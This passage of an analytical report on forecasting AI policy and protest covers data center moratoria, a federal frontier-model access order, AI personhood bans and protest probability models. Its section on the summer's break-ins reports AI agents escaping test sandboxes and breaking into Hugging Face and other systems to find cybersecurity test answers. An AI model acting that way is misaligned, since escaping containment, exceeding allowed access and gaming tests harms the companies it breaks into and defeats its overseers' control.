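Governor Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium bill, but she signed a separate law that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives, and she set up the study council that the bill had called for (*Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*). A forecaster who had asked only whether Maine would pass a moratorium would have recorded no change.

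Elsewhere, politicians mostly followed the public. Alexander quotes the Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg, who called the opposition "very much a bottom up, organic movement". Alexander also reports hearing from a state representative who had learned about the issue from angry residents. By August, the Republican governor of Texas had issued standards for data centers, and Michigan's Republican Senate candidate supported a one-year moratorium.

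Statewide bans remain rare, however. By July, lawmakers in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict new data centers, but only New York had a statewide pause. This may be partly because people object more to a data center near their home than to data centers in general. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of registered voters, including 43% of Republicans, supported limits on construction, a smaller share than the seven in ten who oppose a local data center.

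### The June order on frontier models

The federal government's most important action on AI in 2026 came about very differently. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the resulting system works like licensing, although the order says it does not require a license. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

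Companies and officials acted first in this case. In April, Anthropic had restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, and officials responded to that kind of danger within about two months. Throughout this period, 1% or less of Gallup's respondents named AI as the country's most important problem. When the survey group AIPI polled Americans on June 10–11 about testing AI models before release, its question already described government experts and companies as working together on the testing, so respondents were giving their opinion of a policy that was under way (AIPI, 2026).

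Even if many Americans approved, they had little part in the decision. The arrangement resembles Baumgartner and Jones's account of early nuclear regulation, in which a few agencies and companies made decisions among themselves. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not publish details of the framework. If the nuclear pattern holds, the arrangement could stay stable for years and then change quickly once courts, states or other congressional committees get involved.

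The order also shows the limits of forecasting policy from protest or polls, because someone who followed only those in spring 2026 would have had no reason to expect it.

### The summer's break-ins

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an intruder had entered part of its systems. Bailey explains in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026) that the intruder was an AI agent looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. By July 21, OpenAI had acknowledged that the models were its own. Fortune reports in *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that one of them had also escaped from closed test environments on other occasions, without entering another company's systems. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between July 30 and September 9, according to its *An alignment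 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

These incidents only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They were sudden and pointed to greater harm in the future. But Birkland also requires that officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time, as with an earthquake. Here the companies knew first and decided how much to disclose, and a company that can release bad news gradually can make a trigger event less sudden. OpenAI and two outside research firms published technical reports on August 26, almost six weeks after the first disclosure, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, noted that some details were still missing.

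Advocates were ready to use the incident. By August, Engagious was testing it in focus groups as part of a message supporting safety rules. This met one of Birkland's conditions, that organized groups have a message.

AI's salience hardly changed, however. It was already rising from a low base before the incidents. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, but found that its importance had grown more than any other issue's over the past year. In a poll by The Argument, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. Gallup's July interviews ended on the 19th, before OpenAI had acknowledged its part, so only the later polls can properly test whether the incidents raised salience. In those polls, AI was still at 1% or less. A poll of about 1,000 people could easily miss a rise from 1% to 2%, but not a rise to the 5% cutoff for salience. In early October, the share of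 Americans naming inflation as their most important issue reached a new high, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026).

General attitudes to AI didn't change much either. In Quinnipiac University polls, 55% of respondents in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Even after a summer of news about autonomous agents, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about agents acting on their own. The incidents may have made people more afraid for human survival, but Quinnipiac's report gives no earlier result for comparison.

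The same poll found broad support for action, with 86% in favor of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In October, most voters told Reuters and Ipsos that neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough (Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026)). A Chinese-language account of that poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation. It also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that AI was not most Americans' top concern and shouldn't be.

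Politicians and companies responded more than the public did. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of some AI companies called for a slowdown in September so that regulation could catch up. President Trump rejected the idea because of competition with China, but around the start of October he said that several major developers had agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits. The agreements set no consequences for breaking them, and Congress had passed no AI regulation by then.

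In Kingdon's terms, the summer produced a problem but no change in politics. Neither party had an obvious reason to act, since 51% of adults agreed with neither on AI policy in a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026). The thermostatic model doesn't explain the lack of action, because if the June order had satisfied people, fewer of them should have been asking for more regulation in October. Most people may not have heard of the order, in which case it couldn't have reduced their demand for regulation.

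### Laws that deny AI personhood

The policy window for AI rights may be closing before a movement has formed. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying AI legal personhood, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies and courts from recognizing AI as a person in 2024. The United Foundation of AI Rights was not founded until December 2024.

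Public concern about AI systems seems to have had little to do with these laws. All three also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment, and Utah's passed while campaigners were seeking legal rights for the Great Salt Lake. Legislators who mainly wanted to stop lawsuits on behalf of lakes and animals could add AI to the list with almost no political risk, because nobody was organized to object. Birkland describes hurricanes as another subject without a lobby.

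A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient under state law, deny them personhood, and prevent them from marrying, owning property or managing companies. It would also make people and companies responsible for the harm their AI systems cause. Someone worried about AI risk could support the bill for that provision alone, so a vote for it doesn't necessarily reflect a view on whether AI can suffer.

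These laws would make some campaigns much harder. Advocates in Utah can't ask a judge to recognize an AI system as a person, as lawyers in New York did for Happy the elephant, unless the legislature first repeals the ban. According to Baumgartner and Jones, such arrangements tend to last until opponents find another place to challenge them.

But AI systems could be protected without legal personhood. Utah's law denies personhood to animals, yet cruelty to animals is still a crime there, and a state could similarly forbid people to torment AI systems. The Ohio bill is a greater obstacle to such protections, because it is hard to justify a rule against cruelty to something that the law declares unable to feel. A forecaster should therefore track declarations about sentience separately from bans on personhood, and expect more of both while legislators give up so little by passing them.

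### Lags between event and policy

GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days, a rough measure of how quickly AI products change. The last column of the table shows each lag divided by 641 days.

| Issue | Starting point | Policy | Lag | Lag in GPT-4o lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial slavery | London committee founded, 1787 | Emancipation act, 1833 | 46 years | 26 |
| British slave trade | London committee founded, 1787 | Abolition, 1807 | 20 years | 11 |
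| GM crops in Europe | Mad cow announcement, March 1996 | Five governments refuse approvals, June 1999 | 3 years 3 months | 1.9 |
| Oil spills | *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 months | 0.8 |
| Data centers in New York | Poll in which 44% of Americans welcomed a local one, September 2025 | Pause, July 2026 | 10 months | 0.5 |
| Access to frontier models | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Executive order, June 2026 | About 2 months | 0.1 |

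The two shortest lags ended in executive orders, which a governor or president can issue alone and a successor can cancel. Laws took longer but are harder to undo. If AI keeps changing at its recent pace, a law that takes as long as the European moratorium will arrive after the models that prompted it are out of use. The delay matters less for a general rule, such as mandatory testing, than for a rule about a particular product.

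The lags also depend on the starting date. Congress had been arguing about oil spill bills since the 1970s, so the lag for the Oil Pollution Act is about 15 years if measured from then, rather than 17 months. Similarly, Germany's Greens were already lobbying on genetic engineering in the mid-1980s. The rows also include only issues that led to a policy, and leaving out those on which nobody ever acted makes the average lag look shorter than it is.

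Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, argue that some harm from AI could be so great that governments shouldn't wait for it to happen before acting. They suggest looking for early warning signs, which they call canaries. Experts would list milestones towards a major capability, draw a graph of which depend on which, and pick out those that make many others possible. When AI reached one of these milestones, officials and the public could begin debating. The table shows how early the warning would have to come. If a law takes 17 months even with bills already written, a canary that gives a year's notice is too late for anything but an executive order. Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype, so there isn't yet a record of how much notice it gives.

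### Drafting proposals or building support first

Advocates with limited money have to decide whether to prepare laws for a window that may open soon or to build mass support that could make a later window more productive. An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a window opens. A ready proposal with little public support passes in 20% of windows, and one with a mass movement behind it passes in 50%. Building the movement takes five years, during which nothing passes. The chance of success over n years is

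1 − (1 − ws)ⁿ

where w is the yearly chance of a window and s is the chance that the proposal passes if one opens. For the movement, n starts after the first five years.

| Years available | Proposal first | Movement first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22% | 10% |
| 8 | 28% | 27% |
| 10 | 34% | 41% |
| 15 | 46% | 65% |

On these numbers, writing proposals is the better strategy if the important decisions about AI will come within eight years, and organizing is better if they will come later. Much of the disagreement between the two camps may therefore be about how fast AI will develop. Doing both from the start would give a 52% chance of success over ten years, higher than either alone, but would cost more.

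The best historical argument for preparing proposals in advance is the *Exxon Valdez*, since Congress could act quickly on bills it already understood. New York's pause is further evidence for this, though it reflects less well on people worried about advanced AI. When voters became angry, legislators turned to a pause on construction, which local governments had used many times. No state had an equally familiar way to restrict model training, so a policy window that opened partly because of AI led to a restriction on buildings. Drafting also requires few people, and Harris's evidence that high salience may sometimes make legislation harder suggests that working quietly can be an advantage.

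Mass support can protect a policy after the window closes. President Trump can cancel the June order at any time, and AI companies can abandon the principles they accepted in October. Neither would face much organized opposition if AI remains a low priority for voters. The legislators who rallied in Albany in December had an active constituency behind them, which is probably one reason the bill was still alive six months after it passed.

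Events in 2026 are moving fast, which favors having proposals on AI risk ready now and organizing to make them last. The case for drafting proposals before organizing is stronger for AI rights, because a mass movement is much further away and legislators are already writing the rules. The most useful proposals there would probably be narrow, such as limits on gratuitous cruelty, and wouldn't require anyone to accept AI systems as persons.

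Several predictable policy windows are coming. New York's regulators must hold a technical conference by December 31 and publish a proposal on connecting large users to the grid by February 12, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*, 2026). The legislature meets from January to June, and the state's pause on data center permits ends by July. In Washington, Democrats take control of Congress in January. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have already proposed banning AI data centers until national safeguards exist (Ryan, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The president could veto such a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. But hearings on it would make the idea more familiar, which Kingdon considered a large part of getting a proposal ready.

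## The record of such forecasts, and a worked example

Several research teams have forecast social change and then checked their forecasts. They did well with protests that people were already organizing, and much worse with the start of new movements. This weakness matters for AI because the main question is whether a movement that barely exists will become large.

### Trends in attitudes

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments for social scientists. In the first, 86 teams received 39 months of American data on 12 subjects, including political polarization, life satisfaction and racial bias. Each team chose which to forecast and made monthly predictions for May 2020 to April 2021. Six months later, 120 teams received newer data and forecast the rest of that period.

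The organizers divided each forecast's average error by the average monthly change in the earlier data. If support for a party moved by an average of 2 points a month in that data and a team's forecast missed by an average of 5, the team's score is 2.5. A score above 1 means the forecast's average error was larger than the average error from assuming, during the earlier period, that each month would repeat the last. The scientists' average score was above 1 on nine subjects in the first tournament and eight in the second.

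That test was harsh because the earlier data came mostly from before the pandemic, so the organizers also used three simple rules to forecast the same months: use the historical average, extend a straight line, or start from the latest figure and add random changes similar to past ones. The scientists clearly beat all three rules on one subject in the first tournament and on five in the second. Overall, they were no more accurate than 802 members of the public.

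Teams did better if they used past data instead of theory alone, kept their statistical models simple, or included someone who had published on the subject or entered a forecasting tournament before. Their confidence had no relation to their accuracy. Many based their forecasts on the latest figures. This failed when the pandemic moved several trends sharply, but their errors shrank later as some of those trends returned to normal. The same approach would have worked for Pew's measure of concern about AI since 2023, but would have missed the jump before that.

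### Protests a few days ahead

EMBERS was an automated system, funded by an American intelligence research agency, that forecast protests in ten Latin American countries. From November 2012 it issued about 40 warnings a day, each giving a date, a city, the group expected to protest, the reason and a probability. In *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014) explain that one part of the system searched news sites, blogs, Twitter and Facebook for calls to protest. Other parts tracked protest-related words, followed the spread of posts between users, or extrapolated from recent patterns.

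MITRE, an independent research organization, listed the protests that newspapers reported and scored the warnings against them. A warning could earn one point each for its date, place, group and reason. The score for the date was

1 − min(d, 7)/7

where d is the number of days between the predicted date and the actual one. A warning that was two days off therefore earned 0.71.

The table compares one month's results from the 2014 paper with the three-year results in *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016).

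| Measure | One month, 2014 paper | After 36 months | Funder's target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of protests that matched a warning | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| Share of warnings that matched a protest | 69% | 87% | 80% |
| Average notice | 8.9 days | 9.8 days | 7 days |
| Average quality, out of 4 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

These results are impressive, but the matching rules were generous. Under the basic rules, a warning could match any protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date, which is easy where protests are constant. The notice period also ran until a newspaper reported the protest, which could be a day or more after it happened. A simple model that used only the rate of protests over the previous three months scored about 0.4 points lower than EMBERS on quality. The gap grew to about 1 point when matches also had to be within 300 kilometers. In ordinary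 months, the simple model did about as well as EMBERS.

The most instructive case is Brazil in June 2013, when a rise in bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais set off protests by millions of people. The 2014 paper presents EMBERS's forecasts of these protests as a success. Two years later, Muthiah and colleagues acknowledged that EMBERS had missed the start of the protests, though it tracked their growth and spread well. About 68% of its warnings then came from the part that looked for announcements of protests, so it did best once people had begun to organize.

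EMBERS forecast a nationwide protest in Mexico on December 1, 2014, but missed the cities and the scale, possibly because protesters wrote the date as "#1Dmx", which the software didn't recognize.

A similar system could easily have warned of the London march against AI in December 2026, because the organizers had advertised it. It could also list the data center protests planned for January 2027. Muthiah and colleagues say that the largest protests are usually planned, so the system would probably detect a million-person march about AI a week or more ahead. That much warning is useful to the police or a newspaper, but not to someone in 2026 forecasting what will happen by 2030.

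### The start of new uprisings

In *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015) tried to forecast further ahead. They built separate statistical models from theories about grievances, modernization, resources and political opportunity, and tested each model on cases they had not used to build it. The political opportunity model did best. They then combined the strongest predictors to forecast uprisings in 2011 and 2012, with mixed results. They concluded that people's choices probably matter more than such models allow.

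Researchers often measure this kind of accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with an uprising than to a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 50%. *When the Levee Breaks* (Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari, 2022) reports that Chenoweth and Ulfelder's best model reached about 75%.

Even with an AUC of 75%, most high-risk warnings can be false, because uprisings are rare. Suppose a model puts every country into a high-risk or low-risk group each year, and 60 of 1,000 cases have an uprising. If the high-risk group contains 70% of the uprisings and 20% of the other cases, the AUC is 75%. The group then contains 42 uprisings and 188 false alarms, so a high-risk warning is right only 18% of the time.

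Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari improved on this by adding counts of recent political events and comparing eight machine learning and statistical methods. They trained the models on data from 1995 to 2008 and tested them on later years. Their best AUC was 83% for unarmed campaigns, compared with 98% for armed conflicts. The 83% overstates how well they could forecast new movements, because the data include campaigns already under way.

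For 2011, the model they examined most closely gave Egypt a 51% chance of an unarmed campaign and Morocco 98%, and both had one. But it gave Tunisia, where the Arab Spring began, a 0.3% chance, Bahrain 0.2% and Jordan 0.1%, and all three had campaigns too. Kuran's argument that hidden opinions make revolutions surprising would explain such misses, though the model may instead have lacked good data on what was happening in those countries.

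Other kinds of upheaval are easier to forecast. In 2010, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues published a model that distinguished unstable countries from stable ones two years ahead with over 80% accuracy. It covered civil wars and reversals of democracy, which are quite different from a protest movement about a technology. All these models are built from hundreds of comparisons between countries, and no similar dataset exists for new technologies.

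### Forecasts about AI rights

Before the 2021 AIMS survey, Sentience Institute researchers predicted the results and gave each prediction a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Pauketat (2022), in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, reports that 53 of 77 results, or 69%, fell inside their ranges. At 80%, about 62 would have. The ranges were too low on 18 items and too high on six, so when the researchers missed, they usually underestimated how often people would agree.

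Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, did worse. In March 2022, after the interviews but before the results came out, 30 to 47 of them answered each of five questions.

| Statement | Median forecast | Survey result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI could be possible | 41% | 35% |
| Support a global ban on developing sentience in AI | 25% | 58% |
| Support legal rights for sentient AI | 14% | 37% |
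| AI welfare is one of the world's most important social issues | 3% | 30% |
| AI may harm future generations | 65% | 69% |

The survey results for the last four statements appear to leave out people who chose "no opinion". Including them would lower support for the ban to about 48% and support for legal rights to about 32%, which is still roughly double what the forecasters expected.

The largest error, on AI welfare, probably arose because people readily agree with a statement that a pollster suggests. The forecasters may have been thinking about salience, in which case 3% was, if anything, too high. They were also predicting only opinion at the time, which is easier than predicting how it will change by 2030.

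Caviola and Saad (2025) collected longer-range forecasts for *Futures with Digital Minds*. In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people, including researchers on AI and consciousness, philosophers and professional forecasters. A digital mind here means a computer system that can have subjective experiences. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

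Respondents then considered the world ten years after the creation of the first digital mind, assuming that this happened by 2040. They expected 60% of citizens to believe that digital minds existed, 50% to support protecting them from harm, and 30% to support civil rights for them. They gave a median probability of 37.5% that the rights of digital minds would be among the five most contentious issues in US politics. Answers to that question varied widely, with the middle half spanning 59 percentage points.

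Multiplying 40% by 37.5% gives a 15% chance that this would happen through a digital mind created by 2040. That figure leaves out the chance that people could fight over AI systems that only seem to be conscious. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. Nobody will be able to score most of these forecasts for decades, if ever.

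### Betting on AI protests

Traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money, gave a 74% chance to *We will see a 100k person anti-AI protest before 2030* and a 20% chance to *Will a protest attracting 100,000 participants against AGI development occur before 2030?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Both prices are earlier ones with no date, so current odds may differ.

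Both questions require the same turnout by the same deadline, so much of the difference probably comes from which protests count. A march against job losses could satisfy the broader question without mentioning AGI. Even on that question, traders asked whether simultaneous protests in several cities would count and whose crowd estimate would decide the result. *Major protest against automation/AI dev. by 2028?* stood at 71%, and it could be satisfied by half a million people anywhere in the world or by a smaller crowd that was large for the country's population.

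Two other questions show the effect of turnout more clearly because they differed only in the number of participants required. The market probability was 13% for *Will a protest attracting 1000 participants against AGI development occur before 2025?* and 5% for *Will a protest attracting 10,000 participants against AGI development occur before 2025?* Raising the required turnout tenfold cut the probability by a bit more than half. If the same ratio held between 100,000 and a million, the 20% and 74% above would become about 8% and 28%. Two small markets are weak evidence for that assumption, but the calculation shows how much a forecast can depend on the turnout threshold in the question.

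The record of these markets is too short to judge. For the Manifold market *Large anti-AI protest in a Western country by EOY2025?* to resolve as yes, a protest had to draw 10,000 people by the end of 2025. Its price was 11% at one point, and it later resolved as no. An event with an 11% chance should fail to happen about nine times in ten, so this result is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good.

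### A million protesters over AI risk

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that a million people will demonstrate over AI risk on one day in the United States by the end of 2030. This is ten times the turnout cutoff for a mass movement. The inputs below are illustrative:

- There is a 0.6 chance of a major trigger event.
- High salience follows with a probability of 0.4 if there is a trigger, and 0.1 if there isn't.
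- Given high salience, there is a 0.3 chance that a million people turn out.

The probability of high salience is

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28

and the probability of the protest is 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.084, or 8.4%.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Result with a lower value | Result with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger event | 0.6 | 5.7% (at 0.3) | 12.0% (at 1.0) |
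| High salience after a trigger | 0.4 | 4.8% (at 0.2) | 15.6% (at 0.8) |
| High salience without a trigger | 0.1 | 7.8% (at 0.05) | 9.6% (at 0.2) |
| Mass turnout given high salience | 0.3 | 4.2% (at 0.15) | 16.8% (at 0.6) |

Doubling the turnout factor doubles the result, while treating the trigger as certain raises it only to 12%. Forecasters should therefore spend more time studying what makes people protest than imagining AI disasters.

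The trigger estimate of 0.6 over four years is about 20% a year. A forecaster could check it by counting past AI incidents that dominated the news, after deciding what qualifies. If the break-ins of summer 2026 qualify, another trigger by 2030 is almost certain. But they barely changed salience, so the chance of high salience after a trigger should then be lower. With a trigger probability of 0.95, that chance would have to fall from 0.4 to about 0.29 to leave the total probability of high salience unchanged. Someone who uses a loose definition of a trigger to estimate how likely one is, and a strict definition to estimate its effect, will overestimate the total.

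Gallup's archive would be the best evidence on salience. A researcher could list sudden events of the past few decades and count how many pushed a minor issue past 5% in three consecutive polls. AI also has to compete with familiar problems, and *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026) names three that are unlikely to disappear by 2030.

Turnout is limited less by how many people are concerned than by who would organize them. About 52% of American adults, or roughly 140 million people, are more concerned than excited about AI, so a march of a million would need one in 140 of them. Among Dutch opponents of cruise missiles, one in 18 marched. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a large membership organization, such as a national union, makes AI a main cause. If the chance of a million marchers is 0.55 with such an organization and 0.05 without one,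 the average is still 0.3. Once the forecaster knows whether an organization has joined, the total becomes 15.4% if one has and 1.4% if none has.

The calculation also assumes that a million people won't march unless salience is high. Yet the environment and abortion both have large movements despite low salience. Allowing a 2% chance of mass turnout if salience is not high would raise the total from 8.4% to 9.8%.

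The inputs could all be too high or all too low. With values of 0.3, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.05, in the order of the table, the total is 0.3%. With 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, it is 28%. Neither set is absurd, so the estimate of 8.4% is not precise to a tenth of a percentage point, and the decimal is included only so that readers can check the arithmetic.

### Choosing the reference class

The turnout factor depends heavily on which past cases the forecaster treats as similar.

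| Reference class | Turnout factor | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty communities facing risky energy projects | 0.05 | 1.4% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear power, GM crops and nanotechnology | 0.25 | 7% |
| President Trump and the Iran war, as targets of protest | 0.5 | 14% |
| Only causes that have already drawn a million people | 1.0 | 28% |

The energy communities are the only class assembled without first checking for protest, but a town fighting a gas terminal is very different from a country worried about AI. The four technologies are closer in subject to AI. In June 1982, about a million people rallied in New York against nuclear weapons, and none of the other three technologies has drawn an American crowd of that size. One success in four cases gives a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 81%, which would put the total between 0.2% and 23%. The list is also hand-picked, and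 it includes technologies that never became prominent in American politics, even though the factor applies only when salience is high.

In the third row, the No Kings protests against President Trump count as the success and the war with Iran as the failure. Both issues were prominent, as the factor requires, but two cases are too few to make a class. The last row is the clearest example of choosing cases because they succeeded. Anyone who argues that AI will produce huge marches because nuclear weapons did is close to doing the same.

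A reasonable rough estimate, giving most weight to the middle rows, is perhaps 5% to 15%. A forecaster who thinks mass layoffs are likely might go higher, because workers would then be protesting on their own behalf and through existing unions.

### A shorter estimate for AI rights

For AI rights, a million marchers is too high a bar to be informative. A better question is whether 10,000 people will demonstrate in the United States on one day by the end of 2030 to demand protection for AI systems for their own sake. The illustrative inputs are a 0.3 chance of a prominent case, such as credible evidence that a company's model suffers, and a 0.2 chance that AI rights then become a national dispute. Without such a case, the chance of a dispute is 0.02. Given a dispute, the chance of 10,000 marchers is 0.15:

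(0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02) × 0.15 = 0.011

The result is about 1%, even though the turnout threshold is 100 times lower. The forecaster could make the dispute measurable by requiring a vote on the subject in at least one house of Congress.

The evidence for these inputs is thinner than for AI risk. Animal advocacy suggests that allies can eventually turn out in large numbers, since a 1990 march for animal rights in Washington drew tens of thousands of people. But that was more than a century after Americans founded their first animal protection societies. The #keep4o campaign spread within days, but mostly online and mainly for the benefit of users. If that campaign is the better guide, a turnout factor of 0.02 would lower the estimate to about 0.15%. If people attached to their chatbots come to see themselves as defending a friend, a factor of 0.4 might be reasonable, which would raise the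 estimate to 3%.

Petitions and legal protection need separate forecasts, since either could come without a march.

### Signs to watch

Forecasters can decide in advance how much new evidence should change their estimate. Suppose a march of 10,000 people over AI risk by the end of 2027 has a 90% chance of happening if a million-person protest is coming by 2030, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Seeing that march would raise the estimate for the larger protest from 8.4% to about 22%, and reaching the end of 2027 without one would lower it to about 1%. The 90% and 30% are guesses, but writing them down beforehand makes it harder to dismiss the evidence if no march happens.

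The largest marches are growing from a low base. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* reports that one PauseAI protest in 2025 drew about 60 people, while Mills reports around 1,000 at the November 2026 rally. The overview also describes a protest by animation workers at a festival in Annecy, France. A Belgian union led the protest, and more than 20 other European unions and industry groups supported it. If American unions backed a similar protest and their members turned up, that would be a stronger sign of public concern than another march of committed activists.

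| What to watch for AI risk | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup's question on the most important problem | AI reaches 3% in two consecutive polls | AI stays at 1% in three polls after a major trigger event |
| Unions, churches and other membership groups | Thousands of members attend a protest whose first demand is about AI | Groups sign statements but few members attend |
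| Data center protests in January 2027 | Many participants live far from any project | Nearly all live near one |
| Workers who fear that technology will make their jobs obsolete | The share rises well above Saad's 27%, and workers blame their employers | The share falls back to 20% |

The estimate would also fall if no major trigger occurred by the end of 2028, because only two years would remain for one to happen and for people to organize. At the same yearly rates, it would be about 5%.

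The signs for AI rights are different.

| What to watch for AI rights | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Professional associations | One recommends precautions for AI systems already in use | Experts come to agree that current designs can't be conscious |
| Users of retired models | They protest in person and stay organized after the model is gone | They post online for a few weeks and stop |
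| Campaign groups | They gain thousands of human members | They still have a handful |
| What chatbots say about themselves | More claim to have feelings or ask for protection | Companies train them to avoid such claims |

The respondents in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median probability of 80% that, ten years after the first digital mind, at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently claim to deserve legal protection. They also pointed out that companies may train their systems not to make such claims, to avoid controversy and regulation.
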